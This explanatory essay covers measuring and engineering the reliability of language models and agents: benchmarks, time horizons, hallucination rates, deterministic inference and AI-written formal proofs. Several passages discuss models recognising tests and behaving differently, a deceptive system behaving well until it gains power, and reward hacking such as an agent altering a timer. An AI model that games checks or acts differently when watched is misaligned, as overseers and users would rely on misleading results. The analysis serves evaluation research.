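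Achiam's proposal makes most sense for products in ordinary use. New York could have set an acceptable error rate for questions about wages and then measured the actual rate. Byrnes concedes much of this. When a commenter suggested aiming for very high success rates on narrow tasks, he replied that language models could probably reach 99.99% on a specific task in a specific situation. He compared this to a car that works perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. Only engineers who understand the car well can predict from its performance on the track how it will perform in the rain.

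His argument against long lists is weaker for such products. A list of examples helps testers agree on what counts as a failure, which a single line cannot do. Companies also employ people without specifying everything they should do, and protect themselves with spending limits, second signatures and audits. Similar limits can be placed on an agent, but they would offer much less protection against a capable system that was trying to get around them, which is what worries Byrnes. Another commenter proposed that many copies of an AI could check one another, like redundant parts in a machine. But copies of one model share the same flaws, just as Ariane 5's two measuring units did.

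### What disasters teach

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it. They also argue that a high AUC ("area under the curve", a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart) cannot establish safety, because harm often comes from the way people, software and organisations interact.

One of their examples is a program that selected American patients for extra medical care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients had received less treatment for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Testing whether it predicted costs accurately would not have revealed the problem.

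Other lessons concern management. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their production targets, and the late shift did not recognise the danger. Kroll and colleagues see similar haste in the race to release AI models. They also criticise companies that rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and a nurse fails to notice, the nurse may get the blame. Yet people who mostly watch a machine tend to lose concentration, and they may lack the information to overrule it.

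Kroll and colleagues find a more hopeful precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline that Google and other companies use to keep online services running. Managers agree in advance on an error budget. For example, a service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that time, the team can delay new features until the service is more stable. Senior managers can overrule the team, but they have to account for it afterwards.

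This is good evidence that companies can make complex, constantly changing software dependable. But availability is easy to measure, because a computer can detect an outage within seconds. New York's chatbot could have been available for 99.9% of a month and still given illegal advice throughout. An outage also costs the company money, while a wrong answer may harm the user instead. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation or other outside pressure may be necessary when a company's interests conflict with safety.

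The past disasters that Kroll and colleagues cite cannot show how much rushing work and discouraging bad news raise the risk, because many organisations do both without suffering a disaster. They do acknowledge gaps in the evidence for some remedies. Experiments have found that appointing someone to play devil's advocate has little effect, and nobody has established how much documentation reduces risk.

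They also refuse to treat AI itself as a possible source of catastrophe, because they think doing so distracts from how real systems cause harm. That does not settle whether a system could pursue goals of its own. If one did, and behaved well only during testing, the managers and safety staff they want to empower would be relying on misleading test results.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that older methods apply. They expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to build products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous uses to take longer still. They found about 50 kinds of program that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as those that estimate criminal risk, and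 most used statistical techniques that were decades old.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat and aircraft companies once sacrificed safety to compete, until regulation made them bear more of the cost. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause this, but the sample is small, and Waymo also started early and had the backing of Google's parent company.

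The history of steamboats only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the first federal steamboat law had no detectable effect. They themselves describe social media as an industry where neither competition nor regulation did enough, partly because harm was hard to trace to a product. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice may be more like harm from social media in this respect than like an air crash, which is obvious when it happens.

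Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk. They think a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so one that followed orders in absurdly literal ways would fail early. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, can examine a model's internal workings, and can add other defences outside the model.

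Starting with minor tasks will expose a system that makes the same mistakes everywhere, but not one that behaves well only when little is at stake. Engineers have already seen products behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The zero-failure calculation also holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Deception may well be an engineering problem, but more tests of the same kind would not solve it.

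### The objection from speed

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the prediction of slow adoption. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, whatever cautious institutions do. Hospitals had to buy and install the old sepsis tools, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also describes an update to the chatbot Grok that the group says nobody had tested. The update led Grok to publish abusive posts for hours and call itself "MechaHitler". Grok's developer soon put it back online, and millions of people kept using it.

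These examples show that people can adopt a general-purpose model without any of the checks that delay a medical device. They are weaker evidence of how much harm results, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

The group's main argument is that institutions, which needed decades to deal with boilers and aircraft, would not have time to adapt to AI. Writing in 2025, it expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to become far more capable. In the joint essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agreed that they differed over the pace of change. One expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while the other expects gradual change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that gradual effects at first would not prove that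 AI is a normal technology.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the normal-technology argument but asked what would happen if it was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They would still rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and other targets than restrict models, partly because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. But they say the US government has done little of this, so their remedy depends on institutions acting faster than they have so far.

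Speed affects some of the older methods more than others. New laws and technical codes can take decades, as they did after the first steamboat explosions and the Comet losses. Existing law can work faster. Moffatt won under ordinary negligence rules 15 months after talking to the chatbot. A company with an error budget can stop a release within days.

Heavy use can also provide evidence quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes a particular harm less than once in ten million tasks, a developer needs about 30 million tasks without that harm. A service that handles ten million tasks a day reaches that number in three days, while the world's airlines need most of a year to make 30 million flights. But the result is useful only if someone would notice the harm, and it applies only to that version of the model and that pattern of use. A developer who replaces the model every few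 months must start counting again or justify relying on the old model's record.

Even slow progress might not be enough to make an AI system safe if it pursued goals of its own. Engineers made boilers and airliners safer by studying the ones that failed and building better ones. They could not do that if the AI system's first serious failure put it beyond human control. Slower progress would give researchers more time to understand the system beforehand, as Byrnes wants, but they could not wait for an accident to learn from.

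## Measuring how reliable a language model is, 2023–2026

Before anyone depends on a language model, most developers test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way to mark the answers. They run the model on each task, often only once, and report the percentage it gets right. A buyer who sees this percentage doesn't know whether the model would get the same tasks right again.

Suppose two models both score 90%. The first always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. The second has a 90% chance of solving any task. A company that found out which tasks the first model fails could avoid using it for them. That precaution wouldn't work with the second model, which might fail at any task.

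Researchers use two measures to tell such models apart. The probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds is called pass@k, and the probability that all k runs succeed is called pass^k. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The erratic model has a 99.999% chance of solving a task at least once in five runs, but only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of solving it all five times. The steady model scores 90% on both measures.

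Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is useful to a programmer who can try five versions of a program and keep one that works. An airline whose agent handles refunds needs pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because five customers with the same request should all get the right answer.

### Twelve measures for agents

An agent can succeed on every run and still be hard to rely on, for example if its costs vary widely. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

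| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
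| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded requests, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks that the agent is 80% sure about succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is surer of its successes than of its failures |
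| Predictability | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

To measure outcome consistency, testers run a task several times and work out its success rate p. The task then scores

(2p − 1)²

A task that an agent completes four times in five has p = 0.8 and a consistency score of 0.6², or 0.36. A task it always completes scores 1, and so does a task it always fails, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy. As a result, an agent's consistency on a task drops from 1 to 0 when it goes from always failing to succeeding half the time, even though it has become more useful.

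Testing with few runs also makes agents look steadier than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average over five runs because chance often produces four or five matching results.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They left out the remaining 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

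Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used another language model to judge whether the agent had broken a rule, such as the one to check a customer's identity first.

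The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose only slightly across models released over 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench's customer service tasks have a fixed structure, while GAIA's open-ended tasks give an agent more ways to fail.

Some dimensions improved much more than others. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. A company would need this ability to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

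Agents handled broken tools well, but many became less accurate when only the wording of a request changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always use the same one.

Marking errors can distort these measures. An agent that solves a task and says it is sure will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the team removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, measured accuracy and calibration both improved.

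Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that they tried only one set of supporting software with each. The model that judged safety can make mistakes. Running at temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. In the version published in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in how an early version calculated outcome consistency.

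One objection is that developers need only make models more accurate, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Developers also keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

Models come close to perfect accuracy on easy questions, where requiring consistency has a clear effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, layouts or details.

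The Google researchers ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The table compares this chance with accuracy on a single try. The last column shows what that chance would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | One try | All 16 correct | All 16, if independent |
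|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were less than seven points apart on a single try and 29 points apart when all 16 had to be right.

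All the models did much better than the figures in the last column because their failures were concentrated on a few questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it got right only sometimes. A single run will expose a question that a model always gets wrong, but testers may need many runs to notice one that it gets wrong occasionally.

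A model that failed one of the four versions of a question usually got the other three right, which suggests that it had the necessary ability. But models from different companies often failed the same version. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three versions together produced 11. A model used to check another company's model is therefore likely to share some of its failures.

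About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-answer score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

People also make mistakes on easy questions. Four people answered the original question in each family with only pen and paper, and they were right 91% of the time. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. Four people answering once each are only roughly comparable to one model answering repeatedly, but the result shows how demanding a test becomes when a single mistake counts as failure.

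The results of *Humanity's First Exam* don't contradict those of Rabanser and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right on 74% of families, up from 50% for Fable 5.1, but its single-try accuracy also rose, from 86% to 93%. More accurate models nearly always do better on pass^k, while (2p − 1)² measures consistency separately from accuracy. The exam also gives models no tools and only one turn, so it cannot show whether an agent would stay consistent over a long job.

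### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, and agents are often several times faster.

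METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The numbers a and b are chosen to fit the agent's results. Each doubling of t lowers the left-hand side by b. METR can use the fitted curve to find the task length at which p is 50%, 80% or any other value.

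The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 30 seconds.

That last figure is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has.

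This reasoning is weaker than it looks because the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. As METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limitations, both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. If an agent gets better at long tasks it used to fail, the curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can drop even though the agent has become no worse at short tasks.

A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would succeed five times in a row on about 34% of all the tasks, compared with about 3% if it had an even chance on every task.

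The difference between solving a task sometimes and solving it reliably matters even more on long jobs. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, one set of tests included 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

In METR's original results, the leading models' time horizon, meaning the length of task they could complete, doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities useful for AI research were still growing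 fast and becoming harder to measure.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. METR reported that changing its set of tasks in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable human measurements for 29% of its 228 earlier tasks and relied on an expert's figure for each. They also found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

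Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about the trend. Varying the assumptions about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were consistently faster or slower than typical specialists.

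A long 50% horizon is impressive evidence of what a model can do, but a manager can't use it to decide which jobs to leave unsupervised. If a model fails at a job half the time, someone still has to check each result, and checking a day's work may take hours.

### Answering without knowing

A model does less damage by admitting that it doesn't know something than by making up an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models make up answers with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it could not answer correctly.

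Rates differ widely among leading models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index…* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1…* (2026), it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the most consistent model in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a model that is very consistent on easy questions can still give confident wrong answers to hard ones.

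The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right, so a user can't work out from it alone how many wrong answers to expect. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest gives about seven, but it also declines to answer 53 questions. The more cautious model might suit a doctor better than someone writing a pub quiz.

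People do not reliably spot the wrong guesses. Zhao cites a 2024 study of three model families in which training models to follow instructions made them right more often, but also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People asked to check the answers missed some errors, particularly on difficult questions.

### One model, different users

All these tests give each model a single set of scores, but its users may have very different experiences. Zhao compares two kinds of testing to driving practice and a driving examination. During practice, an instructor repeats the manoeuvres a learner finds hard. An examiner follows a set procedure meant to resemble ordinary driving and decides whether the learner is good enough.

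*Humanity's First Exam* is closer to practice. It includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so it can help developers find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often users will run into them. To estimate that, testers have to weight the results by the user's operational profile, which is how often the user makes each kind of request.

Suppose that Claude Opus 5.5 fails on 8.8% of questions like those in the exam, as it did there on a single try, and on 0.1% of all others. For an office worker who asks such questions 1% of the time, the failure rate is

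0.01 × 8.8% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.19%

An insurance clerk who sends photographs of damaged cars might ask such questions 30% of the time. The same calculation then gives about 2.7%, roughly 14 times the figure for a 1% share, for the same model. Both shares are invented, but a company could measure the real ones from its records.

Zhao adds that users also word the same request differently. A calculator treats "17+25" the same with or without spaces, while a language model may answer two versions of one question differently. Let P(d) be the share of a user's requests that ask for d, K(x|d) the share of those requests that the user words as x, and F(x) the probability that the model fails on that wording. Then

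Probability of failure = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x|d) · F(x)

where the second sum covers all the ways the user might word d. The effect of wording can be very large. Zhao cites tests of the older model LLaMA-2-13B in which changing only the format of a prompt, and not its meaning, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. But such tests do not reveal how often real users choose the bad formats.

Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, a bank may count a referral to a human adviser as a success even if it annoys the person who has to wait.

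Zhao proposes making a narrow claim that testers can check. For example, a company might accept a chatbot for billing disputes only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong advice or the disclosure of private data. If the failure rate in tests is 1.8% but the results cannot rule out rates up to 2.9%, the company should not accept the chatbot yet. The claim would apply to one version of the service and one group of customers, and have a review date.

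Rabanser and colleagues are less sure that the traditional definition of reliability can yet be applied to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance every website and tool it will encounter. They therefore offer measures that testers can use now and hope for stricter definitions later. Their view only partly conflicts with Zhao's proposal, which covers chatbots and similar services and leaves full agents to future research. Nobody has yet tested Zhao's full method on a real service.

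Some organisations already test models on their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks its staff do. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch learns more from this than it could from any public benchmark, though a law firm or a shop might get different results.

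### Cheap runs, costly checks

Running the tests is no longer the main difficulty. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers to compare 18 models. Under the zero-failure rule, a developer needs about 3,000 successful tests in a row to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, and a program can run that many short tests in a day.

METR estimates that its roughly 1,000 runs of a new model should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment and tasks break and staff have to check the results for reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent gets credit for a task without doing it. An agent asked to speed up a program, for example, might alter the timer instead. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

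Many testers use a language model to judge whether answers are correct because people are slow and expensive. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed those marked wrong, flagging about 3% of them as possibly acceptable. This suggests that few correct answers were marked wrong, but a review of only those answers cannot find wrong answers that Gemini accepted.

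Testers also favour tasks that are easy to mark. Computers can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, so programming and arithmetic tasks fill many benchmarks. Developers can also train a model by trial and error most easily on these tasks. Newsroom America describes how METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A high score on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model does work that requires judgement.

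Large numbers of tests can also contain less information than they seem to. Suppose that a company collects 2,000 answers from 100 conversations, each with 20 answers. If one answer goes wrong, the next may build on it. A standard formula divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers in each conversation and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.2, the 2,000 answers are worth only about 417 independent ones:

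2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 417

The company could solve this problem by starting more conversations. It could also treat each conversation as a single test, but it would then have only 100 tests, far too few to demonstrate a low failure rate.

Results also go out of date quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they compared came out after that. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions, but by the main test Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting its requests to a newer model. A company whose software requested the old model would have received answers from one it had never tested. Changes to a service's instructions, document search or filters can also alter the answers, even when the model stays the same.

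### Models that recognise a test

Running more tests does not help if a model behaves differently when it is tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Tests often have tidy instructions, invented names or an obvious trap, and a model can learn to recognise these signs.

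The study did not measure whether models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. If they do, tests could greatly understate how often models fail. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and always follows the rule in those tests. Testers would see a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

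A model can also score too high on a test because its training data included the answers. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. This prevents a model from memorising those questions, but it may still recognise that a new question is part of a test.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real tasks, with private details removed. They can also check a sample of the model's work after release, much as researchers measured Volkswagen's diesel emissions on the road. If the failure rate in use is clearly higher than in testing, either the tests did not represent real tasks or the model behaved differently when tested. Comparing the two rates on closely matched tasks would help to distinguish these explanations, provided that the method of detecting failures works equally well in both settings.

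## Building dependable systems from unreliable models, 2022–2026

If a company measures a language model's failure rate and finds it too high for the job, it can wait for a better model or build a system around the existing one that catches some failures and limits the damage from the rest. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, engineers have adapted several older methods for this purpose. These include making a model's answers repeatable, checking them automatically, passing doubtful cases to people, and restricting what an agent can do.

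### Getting the same answer twice

Engineers usually diagnose a failure by reproducing it. This is hard with a language model because its answers to the same request vary even at temperature zero. *The Unseen Variable* recounts that engineers at Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they made the chips add numbers in the same order every time, all 1,000 answers were identical.

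Thinking Machines found that a model's result for the same request can vary with the size of the batch in which the request is processed. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the chips' parallel cores finish, but this plays no part when a model answers a request, because the same batch of requests always gives exactly the same result. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and then add up the parts. In a large batch, each core handles whole sums. The company's method divides a sum in the same way whatever the batch size, even if this leaves some cores idle.

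In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how a small rounding difference grows. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again while the server was handling other requests. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest soon diverged.

They also measured how much preventing this slows output. On their server, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests required no backtracking. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the batch size constant instead, and produced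 15% to 324% more output than the Thinking Machines approach.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes outputs repeatable in SGLang, a program many companies use to run models. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues thought engineers still used such modes mostly for debugging and testing, and rarely to serve customers.

Results are repeatable only while the system stays the same. A company can therefore pin the version, which means requesting a particular release of a model instead of the supplier's current one. It also has to freeze its own instructions, settings and document search. Before changing any of these, it can run regression tests, which use a saved set of requests with known good answers.

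The average score on such a set can rise even when the new version makes mistakes that the old one didn't. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 saved requests correctly and the new one answers 915. The new version may have fixed 40 mistakes and introduced 25. If those 25 involve refunds, the company may prefer the old version. Random variation makes such changes harder to interpret. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 50 requests correctly, about 25 of the results will differ between two runs of the same model.

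A supplier that controls the model can also end pinning by withdrawing the old version, as Google did with the one that Kelly and colleagues had used to choose their questions. A repeatable answer can be wrong every time. New York City's chatbot would have been easier to correct if it had given every employer the same illegal advice about tips, but employers who followed it would still have broken the law.

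### Checking answers with another program

Programmers have several automatic ways to catch mistakes in code. Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. A type checker examines the code before it runs and rejects mistakes such as multiplying a date by a name. A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, because it verifies each step of a mathematical argument that the program has a stated property for every permitted input.

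These tools suit language models because a model can keep trying until its work passes. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense when writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

Retrying is much less safe when the check is weak. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and b the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. If the check accepts every correct attempt, then

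Share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)b / (p + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a set of tests lets through 1% of wrong programs. If the model writes a correct program half the time, about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong. On a task so hard that only 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted programs are wrong. More attempts will eventually produce a program that passes, but that program is no more likely to be correct. Proof checkers are very small programs that engineers have examined closely, so they can reject nearly all programs that violate the property someone has written down.

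In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this method on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes but can never cover every input.

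Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proof checker Rocq confirmed that no input under 64 megabytes could make the tested program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also repaired bugs it found along the way.

Engineers often compare such projects with seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and the programs running on it). Its proof, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code. The comparison shows how much less work proofs now take, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what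 its specification requires. Claude's proofs rule out crashes and failed built-in checks, but a library they cover could still return the wrong answer every time.

Claude's proofs also assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe mathematically. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete x86 program under Linux. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof using AI models guided by human experts.

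### What a proof leaves out

Proofs have a strong record where they apply. Nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code of seL4 since 2009, despite years of testing and use. A newer program, lean-zip, provides similar evidence for AI-written proofs. Ten AI agents wrote this version of the zlib compression software and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte restores the original.

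*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the proofs so that a Claude agent would not know about them, and the agent ran the program on about 106 million inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two faults outside the proofs. Nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archive headers, where a false file size could crash the program.

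The other fault was in the software that runs all programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. When a program requested memory, this software added 24 to the number of bytes before reserving them. If the request was close to the largest number the computer could hold, the sum wrapped round to a very small number. The program then reserved about 23 bytes and tried to write far more data into them. Like the engineers of Ariane 5, the agents had relied on older software that was safe only while a number stayed small.

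A proof can also establish the wrong property. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, give a real example from mathematics in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). A model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a checker would accept a proof of the false claim.

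The risk grows when a model writes the specification after seeing the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on faulty programs. Most specifications did not let a faulty program pass. When one did, it was usually because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and less often because the specification was too weak. With GPT-5.5, copied mistakes accounted for 82% of these cases. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a well-formed specification that matched the original requirements.

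Ordinary tests can help check a specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared model-written specifications for 110 programs with human-written ones. In some cases the verifier accepted the program, but a test with a known answer exposed a gap in the specification. The researchers also added statements that should fail, and treated it as an error if the verifier accepted one.

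None of this helps much with work that has no exact specification, such as a letter to an angry customer. Even seL4's developers warn on the project's website that users may expect behaviour that the proofs do not cover.

### Voting

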